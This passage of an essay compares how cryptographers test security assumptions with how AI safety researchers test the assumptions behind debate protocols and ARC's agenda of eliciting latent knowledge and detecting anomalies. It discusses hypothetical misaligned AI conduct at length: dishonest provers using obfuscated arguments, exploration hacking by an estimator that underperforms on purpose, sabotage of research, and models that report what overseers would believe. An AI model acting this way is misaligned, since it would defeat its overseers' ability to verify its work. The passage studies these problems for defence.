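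Wikström does not regard this as a criticism of provable security, and election authorities in four countries have used his own provably secure software. He recommends relying on very general assumptions where possible, and combining schemes so that the result stays secure if enough of them do. But he warns that assumptions are rarely independent in practice. For instance, the assumptions that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard would probably fail together. An assumption that supports many schemes attracts scrutiny, but it is also a common point of failure.

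### Replacing a suspect assumption

Program obfuscation aims to make a program unreadable without changing what it does. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and five colleagues proved that the most natural definition is impossible to achieve for programs in general, and suggested a weaker one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Under iO, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might compute x² − 1 and the other (x − 1)(x + 1).

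Nobody knew how to achieve this for all programs until Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed a construction in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*. They used it to build functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen result about an encrypted message and nothing else. The construction relied on a simplified form of multilinear maps, which let people multiply many hidden numbers and learn only whether the result is zero. Its security rested on a new algebraic assumption. As evidence for the assumption, they proved that it held in an idealised model that seemed to capture most natural attacks.

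The maps soon began to fail, though which parts failed depended on what people had assumed about them:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| The original map of 2013 | Hu and Jia broke its use for key agreement among several parties |
| A second map of 2013, built from integers | Cheon, Han, Lee, Ryu and Stehlé did the same |
| A repaired version of the second map, 2015 | Two groups broke it within the year |
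| A third design, 2015 | Coron broke its use for key agreement |
| The 2013 obfuscator | Chen, Gentry and Halevi attacked it in 2017 |

Albrecht and Davidson kept a public record of these attacks in *Are Graded Encoding Schemes broken yet?* *Cryptanalysis of the New CLT Multilinear Map* describes one of the attacks on the repaired version. The attack recovers all of that version's secret parameters and breaks it for virtually every application.

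In October 2015, after Coron's attack, Bernstein (2015) asked in *end of the last multilinear map?* whether every proposed map was now broken. Christopher Peikert answered within half an hour that it depended on the assumption. The assumption needed for key agreement among several parties was false for every candidate, but many obfuscators were unbroken because the attacks used public data that key agreement requires and obfuscators can withhold. Peikert could say exactly what had failed because the different uses of the maps had separate, written assumptions.

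Attacks on obfuscators followed in 2016. One attack used two programs that always output zero. The first was a chain of matrices that change nothing. The other included two matrices that each swap the same pair of entries when the first input bit is 0, so the swaps cancel out. The attack could distinguish the obfuscated versions of these programs for several obfuscators, most of which had security proofs in an idealised model. In that model, an attacker testing a result learned only whether it was zero, but the real test returned a number that attackers could use in calculations.

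This attack did not work against the 2013 construction. The 2017 attack did, but its running time on an ordinary computer grows faster than any polynomial, and it would be fast only on a quantum computer. Gentry and Halevi had helped design the construction they broke in 2017.

By August 2020 more than a hundred papers had used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, observed that every earlier construction had needed a new assumption invented for the purpose, and that several of those assumptions had been broken. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Simple-to-State Hard Problems* (Gay, Jain and colleagues, 2020), from two months earlier, still relied on new assumptions, though simpler ones. Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced them with four assumptions that people had already studied for other reasons.

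Two of the four assumptions concern linear equations with errors. Exact equations in a few hundred secret numbers are easy to solve with school algebra. In "learning with errors", every equation is off by a small random amount. In "learning parity with noise", most equations are exact but a few have random answers, and the solver does not know which. In both cases, the assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell the answers from random numbers. The third assumption is that a function whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The fourth concerns discrete logarithms in groups with a bilinear map, an older tool that multiplies pairs of hidden numbers.

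Earlier work had shown that iO would follow from three of these and one missing component, a generator whose output looks random but can be computed by multiplying its secret inputs at most two at a time. Jain, Lin and Sahai built it from learning parity with noise. They hid the input of an ordinary generator inside the noisy equations. Only a few equations have errors, so a short list of corrections can undo them, and the rest of the calculation needs only products of two secrets. A bilinear map can compute those, so the construction doesn't need the multilinear maps that kept failing.

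This is a great improvement by Goldwasser and Kalai's rule. Learning parity with noise has its roots in work on codes in the 1950s, and cryptographers had used all four assumptions for goals unrelated to obfuscation. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Lin, 2021), a later account with the same title, reduced the four assumptions to three. Every goal that researchers had reached by assuming iO now followed from these assumptions, and they did not have to redo the work because they had stated their results in the way Goldreich recommends.

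The new result has drawbacks. Its assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, which most proofs don't require. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2014) had already objected in *Functional Encryption Without Obfuscation* that schemes built on iO needed either about one assumption for each program or a reduction with an exponential loss. A large quantum computer would also break the assumption about bilinear groups.

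### The isogeny assumption

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key that was meant to resist quantum computers, was broken after eleven years of study. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying protocol in 2011. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that found the secret key for the smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core, which they soon cut to about ten minutes.

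SIKE passed Naor's test easily. Its supporters had published challenges with prize money, and Castryck and Decru solved them in minutes. SIKE did less well on construction independence. The protocol required each party to publish the images of certain points under its secret isogeny, so the assumption was that finding the isogeny stays hard for somebody who has those images. The attack needed the images, and it used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Finding an isogeny without them still appears to be hard, and other schemes rely on that difficulty.

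### The proximity-gap conjectures

Some blockchains use short proofs that a long computation was correct. The party that did the computation encodes its record as long lists of numbers. In a valid list, the numbers are the values of a simple polynomial at many points. The checker looks at a few random positions and, to save work, checks a random combination f + z·g instead of two lists f and g. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, describe the property that makes this safe, called a "proximity gap". Very roughly, if enough combinations are close to valid lists, then f and g are too.

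Suppose we count modulo 7 and call a list valid if all its numbers are equal. Let f be (1, 2, 3, 4) and g be (6, 5, 4, 3). Neither is valid, but f + g is (7, 7, 7, 7), which is (0, 0, 0, 0) modulo 7 and so is valid. For any multiplier z other than 1, the four numbers in f + zg all differ. A checker who picks z at random from the seven possible values is therefore fooled one time in seven. Practical systems work modulo far larger numbers, so the chance of being fooled is tiny as long as few values of z make an invalid pair pass.

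The dispute was about how many errors a list may contain before bad multipliers become common. For encoded lists twice as long as the data, mathematicians had proved the property for errors in up to about 29% of positions and had conjectured it for nearly 50%. If a cheater's list is wrong in 29% of positions, checking one random position misses the errors about 71% of the time, so it takes roughly 200 checks to reduce the chance of being fooled to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 50%, 100 checks are enough. Designers who accepted the conjecture could therefore make this part of the proof about half as long.

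In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation offered a prize for settling the question. Results arrived within days, according to *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement*, an explanation of the dispute by the auditing firm Veridise. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen published first. On 5 November Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the strongest form, up to the theoretical limit, of three conjectures behind several proof systems. Published results had already shown that one of the three was false, but designers had kept using it. A forum post, *When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, then gave a small numerical example that anyone could reproduce.

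A false conjecture does not by itself let anyone forge proofs, but designers lost the justification for their shorter proofs. They could return to the proven bound by checking more positions. Crites and Stewart also proposed weaker replacement conjectures. In April 2026, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck reported further failures near the limit in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, proved the property up to the limit for some related codes. In January 2026, *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* proved it for a variant of the original code. Designers who switch to one of those codes could rely on a theorem.

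Four proof systems relied on these conjectures, so one paper removed support from all of them. The exact statements made such a quick refutation possible, but they had been available for years before the prize gave people a reason to look. Koblitz and Menezes had said mathematicians usually lack such a reason.

### Five tests

These cases suggest that an assumption earns trust mainly by surviving serious attacks. AES has little else in its favour, and SIKE shows that even a decade of attacks can miss something. The other properties matter partly because they make attacks more likely, or make their results easier to interpret. Together they give five tests for any list of assumptions:

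- **Falsifiable.** If the assumption is false, somebody can show it with a demonstration that others can check efficiently.
- **Construction-independent.** People can state it without mentioning the scheme it supports, and without extra conditions that only this scheme needs.
- **Shared.** Other constructions depend on it, so people with different aims have a reason to examine it.
- **Long attacked.** Capable people have tried for years to refute it, and had something to gain by succeeding.
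- **Tight.** The reduction loses little, so the guarantee still holds at the sizes people use.

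## Debate between AI systems: how its assumptions changed, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have worked on the theory of AI debate since 2018, long enough to see how the assumptions of one alignment reduction change as people improve it. They have dropped several assumptions, usually by accepting new ones. Whether this is progress depends on how the new assumptions compare with the old ones on the tests that cryptographers use.

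### Debaters with unlimited computation

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Two systems argue about an answer until their argument ends on a small point, which a person may be able to judge even if they could never have found the answer themselves.

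*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system, the prover, writes and defends the change, while a critic looks for mistakes. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover works through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version it runs without having read the change.

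A debate like this follows one path through a very large argument. If the prover splits every claim into 100 smaller ones and the debate goes three levels down, the complete argument has a million claims at the lowest level, and a person judges one of them. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case relies on debate, compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although nearly all possible games are never played.

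Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that one path can be enough. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations gets the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computation. Such a critic always knows which of the 100 smaller claims is false and can steer the debate towards it, while a real AI system often won't know which one is false.

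### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but they had no remedy for one. A dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose fatal flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

The standard example uses factoring. Suppose the prover claims that N is prime, but N is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The prover divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but to find it the critic would have to factor N. If the critic guesses, it has a 1% chance of choosing the right range, and the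 prover can then split that range into 100 again. After three levels, the critic's chance is one in a million. The dishonest prover is protected by the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, which also protects the users of Rabin's signatures.

This also makes training impractical. Developers would have to run about a million debates to see the critic catch the error once, so the prover would almost always earn a reward for a false claim.

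### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, removed the assumption of unlimited computation. Under its rules, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the prover has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The critic only has to compare these steps with its own and point to one that is wrong, and the judge needs very few human verdicts.

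In the software example, the prover would have to document how and why each piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the argument branches into 100 claims at each of three levels, the prover must write out a million points. The method therefore handles fewer problems than the original proposal, because it excludes tasks whose full justification is too long to write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced an assumption that was certainly false with a restriction that anyone can check for a given task. They also translated one of their theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

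### Estimating instead of refuting

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol that brings back the single path through a large argument. They call it prover-estimator debate, because the second system no longer has to find a flaw and only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that rises with the probability the estimator gave to its answer.
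2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, and an agreed rule works out what they imply for the main claim. If this differs from the earlier figure, the prover gains from the difference when it named the right direction and loses when it named the wrong one.
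4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. At the bottom a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses by the difference between the verdict and the estimator's figure.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the amounts at stake grow at each level.

If the main claim is that N is prime, and this is false, the estimator can give the claim a probability of 0%. It can then say that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor, and that each range is 99% likely to have none. These figures are consistent, so the prover has no inconsistency to exploit. It can still choose a range and bet that 99% is too low. It would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing unless it knows where the factor is.

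Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call soundness. If d is the number of levels and ρ is a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, then for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as anyone likes if the estimator uses more computation. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, by an amount that includes a factor of 2^(3q) when each claim has q smaller ones. With ten smaller claims this factor is about a billion. With 99 it has 90 digits, so the result is only practical when q is small. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody could actually run, because it requires the true answers. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, and training would still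 have to find it.

### Why stability affects usefulness

A protocol that rejected every claim would also be safe, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to prove completeness as well, meaning that an honest prover with a correct argument wins. This is where they need stability, the condition that small errors in sub-claims do not change the truth of the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

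whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Suppose the main claim is true, the debate has one level and ρ is 4. An honest estimator gives the prover 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest one might say that the claim is only 20% likely, which reduces the prover's opening reward to 0.0125. The prover answers that 20% is too low. If the estimator then gives correct probabilities for the smaller claims, they imply that the main claim is certain, and the prover earns a quarter of the 80-point difference, which is 0.2. If the estimator instead doubts the smaller claims to stay consistent with its 20% estimate, stability means that it must be wrong about at least one of them by 20 points or more. The prover chooses that claim, a person judges it to be true, and the prover again earns at least 0.2. Doubting the true claim therefore loses the estimator at least 0.2125 in total,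 compared with 0.0625 if it is honest.

Now suppose that the main claim is true only if all of 99 smaller claims are true, as in a mathematical proof. The estimator can assign an 80% chance to exactly one being false, without identifying which. Its estimate for the main claim is then 20%, as before, although it gives each smaller claim less than a 1% chance of being false. Whichever smaller claim the prover chooses, the prover gains less than 0.01 when a person confirms that claim. The estimator loses about 0.02 in total instead of 0.0625, so it gains overall by assigning a low probability to a true claim.

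An honest prover can lose with an unstable argument, but a dishonest one still loses too, because the soundness proof does not use stability. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects them all. If stability fails, people lose some correct answers but do not accept false ones. This is a great improvement on the 2018 assumption that the critic has unlimited computation. If that assumption failed, the critic could let a false answer through and nobody would notice.

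The guarantee for trained systems is more demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if training has reached the game's equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The proof requires that, for all but a fraction ε ÷ ρ^(d+1) of the questions, the arguments are stable and the prover fully understands them. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600. This reduction is loose by the standards of cryptography, but if the conditions fail more often, the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold, so the developers can see that they no longer have the guarantee.

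### The theorem that was wrong

The first version of the paper claimed similar results with a different definition of stability, but its main theorem was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the July 2026 version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had not worked on the first version, found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

The original definition limited the conditional probability that a smaller claim is wrong, given what is known about the others. The corrected one limits only each claim's overall probability of being wrong. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so that a majority survives unless at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, and that each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more papers are wrong is about two in a hundred million.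 But if one hidden flaw spoils 17 papers at a time, the chance of losing the majority can be 19%, even though each paper still has only a 5% chance of being wrong. The original definition excludes that case, because learning that one paper is wrong makes the others more likely to be wrong. The corrected definition allows it, so an argument has to withstand errors that occur together.

As with the broken signature scheme, outsiders refuted a precise statement and helped to repair the result. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues had a place for this proof, so a developer who had completed the case in 2025 would have cited a false theorem. No developer completed it, because too much else was missing.

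### Catching a false claim by sampling

The theorists who had corrected the proof then worked with Brown-Cohen on a new protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It drops the probability estimates and returns to a critic who challenges claims. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must produce the prover's original answer when applied to these smaller answers. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and the prover loses at once if the sensitivity is too high. Otherwise the critic picks one smaller claim at random and the debate continues with it, until a person judges the last claim.

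In their example, an AI agent has written a paper in quantitative social science and has to defend a statistical assumption. The agreed rule is that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers support it. The prover claims that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most half actually do, so the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who checks a random paper from the claimed two thirds therefore has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a false statement, without knowing beforehand which papers to suspect.

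If the prover claims that 50 of 99 papers support its position, one misdescribed paper is enough to reverse the result. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, the critic can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each smaller claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, every reversal takes at least 17 errors, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, slightly less than 4. If errors have reversed the conclusion, a critic who chooses claims in proportion to their weights has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Li and colleagues prove that ρ-stability, in the corrected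 sense, is equivalent to this sensitivity being at most ρ.

Over d levels, a single run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1 in ρ^d, while the complete argument has q^d points at the bottom. For 99 smaller claims per level and three levels, the figures are:

| What the conclusion needs at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a wrong answer in one run, at least | Points in the complete argument |
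|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 claimed | about 4 | 1 in 64 | 970,299 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first case, about 293 runs are enough to catch a wrong answer with 99% probability. In the last case, the protocol saves no work compared with checking the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most arguments in which every step matters will be mathematical, so that the debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs and use debate only for the less precise claims.

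The new protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. It guarantees soundness for each question separately, rather than on average over many questions. The earlier estimator also had to adapt to whatever the prover did, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. In the new game, honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

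Stability also does well on the cryptographers' tests. It can be defined without mentioning debate, and theorists had studied it for other purposes before anyone used it here. The critic recalculates it for every step, so nobody has to trust the prover's claim that its argument is stable. It is still uncertain how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim it makes, and people must be able to check easily that the agreed rule is appropriate.

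### What no such protocol can do

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. The theory of debate treats people as a black box. The rules may ask for a person's verdict on a question but may not use anything about how the person reached it. Suppose a checker sees the complete argument, is allowed to ask for human verdicts on points at the bottom, and has an honest critic to help. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker must be right with probability at least 1 − ε whichever answer is true, it needs at least

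(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

verdicts. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error, that is at least 63 verdicts.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every verdict supports the prover's answer. The second differs only in a set of verdicts just large enough to reverse the answer. However the checker chooses its questions, there is always such a set that it is unlikely to touch. If it misses that set, it sees the same verdicts in both worlds and cannot tell them apart. The result assumes that the points at the bottom are all different questions, because otherwise a checker could answer many of them at once.

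Better rules for black-box debates can therefore save little more on unstable arguments. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up black-box human judgement. Mathematicians can get far more powerful proofs by looking inside the computation they want to check, but here that would in effect mean reading the code of a person's judgement. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe the same obstacle and add that researchers want guarantees that hold for any black box because nobody knows what abilities future systems will have. Li and colleagues leave open whether some weaker assumption about the structure of human judgement might help. Any such assumption would be a claim about people, so proof alone could not establish it.

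### Doing without an honest debater

All of these protocols need at least one debater to argue for the right answer. Developers hope training will produce one, but Guan and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because oversight matters most when people do not know whether they can trust any AI system.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, drops the assumption for certain computations, including those they call robust. The result of a robust computation does not change when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. In their approach, a single system proves its result to a checker that does not trust it. Guan and colleagues made this more efficient for robust computations by rewinding the system. The checker saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system cannot fit its second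 answer to the first question, because it has no record of that question.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that consult a simple classifier of handwritten digits in place of a human judge. The checker needed about 76 of the classifier's verdicts in a typical run, while calculating the largest example directly needed 67 million. The method also avoids unproven cryptographic assumptions. They mention recent results by AI systems, still under review, that would weaken one of the standard assumptions if correct.

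In exchange, the guarantee fails if the system can store notes anywhere the checker does not rewind. Assuming there is no such storage is better than assuming a debater is honest, since engineers can inspect a computer's connections and storage but not a system's honesty. But the assumption applies to a system in a controlled setting, and few useful AI agents work without outside storage.

### The premises of the debate safety case

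Buhl and colleagues' sketch, published in May 2025, concerns an AI system that does research for the company that built it, on problems that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The system works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a report, and the staff then reset the datacentre. The claim is that the system will not sabotage the research.

They draw the argument as a diagram with a box for each piece of evidence, and they left two of the boxes blank. One was for evidence that small errors in a debate do not change its outcome. The other was for evidence that exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would have reinforced, is the main way for training to go wrong. They describe their belief that it is as "mostly a hunch". The rest of the list had various kinds of support, and later theory has affected only some of it:

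| Premise | Support in the 2025 sketch | What theorists have added |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached the game's equilibrium | Weak evidence from simpler games, and no way to get an exploration guarantee | A game in which honesty is the best choice whatever the opponent does |
| The game rewards correct answers | A forthcoming proof | A corrected proof, then one that covers each question separately |
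| Arguments are stable | None (blank box) | A way to measure the stability of any given argument |
| People judge the final claims well | A proposal for trial debates | Models of what happens when people make mistakes |
| Behaviour does not drift in use | Continued training during deployment | Nothing in the papers above |
| A few errors cause no serious harm | The offline datacentre and its resets, plus a plan to study possible attacks | Nothing in the papers above |

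Almost all the theoretical work since 2018 has gone into the second and third rows. The premise that the game rewards correct answers now requires much weaker assumptions, because the game no longer needs unlimited computation and no longer lets obfuscated arguments win. Anyone who accepts the definitions can now check the proof. The remaining question in the third row is how often useful arguments are stable, which researchers could measure on real debates.

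The assumption in the first row has hardly changed, although a better game may make the equilibrium easier to reach. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier theory analyses a game in which the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In practice, debaters have to learn this from verdicts. In the paper's mathematical model, opposing debaters never learn to solve some problems that cooperating debaters would learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes.

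Exploration hacking could also make the prover's reward misleading in prover-estimator debate. The prover's average reward shows whether it answers correctly only if the estimator plays close to its best. In the safety case both debaters are copies of one model, so a model that held back as the estimator could let a dishonest prover earn as much reward as an honest one. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the estimator further against a fixed prover and checking whether the prover's reward falls, but they call the lack of a robust exploration guarantee a major gap.

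The premise about human judgement now looks harder to satisfy than it did in 2025. Buhl and colleagues expected random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worried only about systematic ones. In ordinary learning problems, a system's error rate approaches the rate of wrong feedback, but Lechner and colleagues found debate problems where it does not. If a learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k misjudged rounds can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Their result allows for the worst possible misjudgements, so it does not refute the expectation about random ones, but the safety case can no longer assume without argument that random mistakes cancel out.

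Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat the human verdicts as the definition of a correct answer. They study a single AI system whose claim is checked by a person who may make mistakes. The chance that the person accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. If both chances are 95% in every round, ten rounds guarantee only about a 36% chance of acceptance. Adding rounds protects better against false claims but also gives true claims more chances to be rejected.

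There is some evidence about real judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cautions that most positive results for debate come from settings where the judge could not see the reference material.

The last two rows of the table depend on the setting, and no theorem about debate applies to them directly. Buhl and colleagues propose to prevent drift by continuing to train the system on debates about its actions while it works. This is possible only where mistakes are easy enough to correct afterwards. They also assume that sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, and that the system's error rate is low enough to make that many unlikely. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and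 sabotage needs five bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of five or more in one session is about 5%. If they can cluster, the chance could be as high as 40% with the same average. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, so they cannot assume that errors are independent. They rely on resetting the datacentre to keep errors from accumulating across sessions.

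Even a system that always gave correct answers might do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that its overseers would not want disclosed. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour among their open problems, and say that their low-stakes premise will probably not hold for the most dangerous systems.

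## The Alignment Research Center's chain of subproblems

The theory of debate consists of theorems, so a sceptic who accepts the definitions can dispute only the assumptions. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead replaced the problem of alignment with a narrower problem, then replaced that with a still narrower one, each time hoping that solving the new problem would help with the old one. Even if all the mathematics is correct, solving the last problem might not help with alignment.

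### The diamond in the vault

The chain starts from an example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. An owner keeps a diamond in a vault, watches it through cameras, and has an AI model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model sometimes predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, and sometimes because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The owner wants to know which.

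To predict the pictures, the model presumably has to work out what will happen to the diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), one of the plans that Soares criticised, means training the model to report this honestly. The obvious method is to ask whether the diamond is safe and reward right answers whenever people can check them. But a model that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe gives the same answers as an honest model in all of those cases, so it earns the same reward. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and then people don't know which answer to reward.

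ARC drew its whole programme as a diagram in 2024. At the top is alignment itself, and two problems feed into it. One is ELK, and the other is "alignment robustness", which means keeping a system aligned when it meets inputs unlike those in its training. At the bottom are "heuristic explanations", mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. ARC hoped to use them in two ways:

- "Low probability estimation" would put a number on failures too rare to turn up in tests.
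- "Mechanistic anomaly detection" would notice when a familiar result has an unfamiliar cause, such as a tampered camera.

An arrow in the diagram means only that solving one problem should help with another. ARC adds in a footnote that solving a problem sometimes requires solving all the subproblems below it, and sometimes only one.

Estimation and anomaly detection both depend on heuristic explanations, so although either might expose a model that is waiting for a chance to do harm, neither is a backup if those explanations fail. ARC also listed seven subproblems under explanations, including how to measure an explanation's quality and how to stop the search for one from biasing the estimate. Most of these look like they would have to be solved together.

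### Arguments weaker than proof

A heuristic argument gives good reason to believe something without proving it. For example, mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, so if primes were scattered independently, about 52 of every 10,000 numbers there would begin a twin pair. This rate falls as numbers get larger, but so slowly that the total should grow without limit. Primes are not quite independent, because if one number is odd, so is the number two places later. Correcting for this and for similar facts about other divisors raises the estimate from 52 to about 69.

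ARC wants computers to find and use such arguments about neural networks. It does not want to rely on people understanding them, because it thinks people may be unable to follow the structures that matter for safety. Training would produce the explanation alongside the network. David Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that mathematicians have a formal language for proofs but have never had one for heuristic arguments. He thinks creating one would revolutionize mathematics.

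ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out an early version of the plan in three steps: define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened "because of" the explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It considered the second step the most likely to fail, because it had no simple account of why finding explanations should be feasible.

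### The no-coincidence conjecture

This plan assumes that the explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", under which apparent outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, turns a version of the principle into an exact conjecture about circuits, which are sequences of simple logical operations on bits.

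Let C be a reversible circuit, meaning that every gate in it can be undone, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V which takes C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
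- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Take n = 10, so that the circuit turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. A random output ends in ten zeros one time in 1,024, so about a thousand of these inputs should lead to such outputs. If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the 30-bit strings, as researchers conjecture, the chance that none of them does is

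(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴,

or about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Anyone who finds such a circuit should suspect a reason, and sometimes the reason is obvious. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so it has property P, and one line of advice can point this out.

At this size, though, there are so many circuits that some could have property P by luck. ARC suggests drawing circuits at random with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of 40,320 kinds. For n = 10, that allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits. But as n grows, the chance that a circuit has P by luck falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and each has about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ of having P by luck. No lucky example should exist at that size, so any circuit with P should have some structure that explains it.

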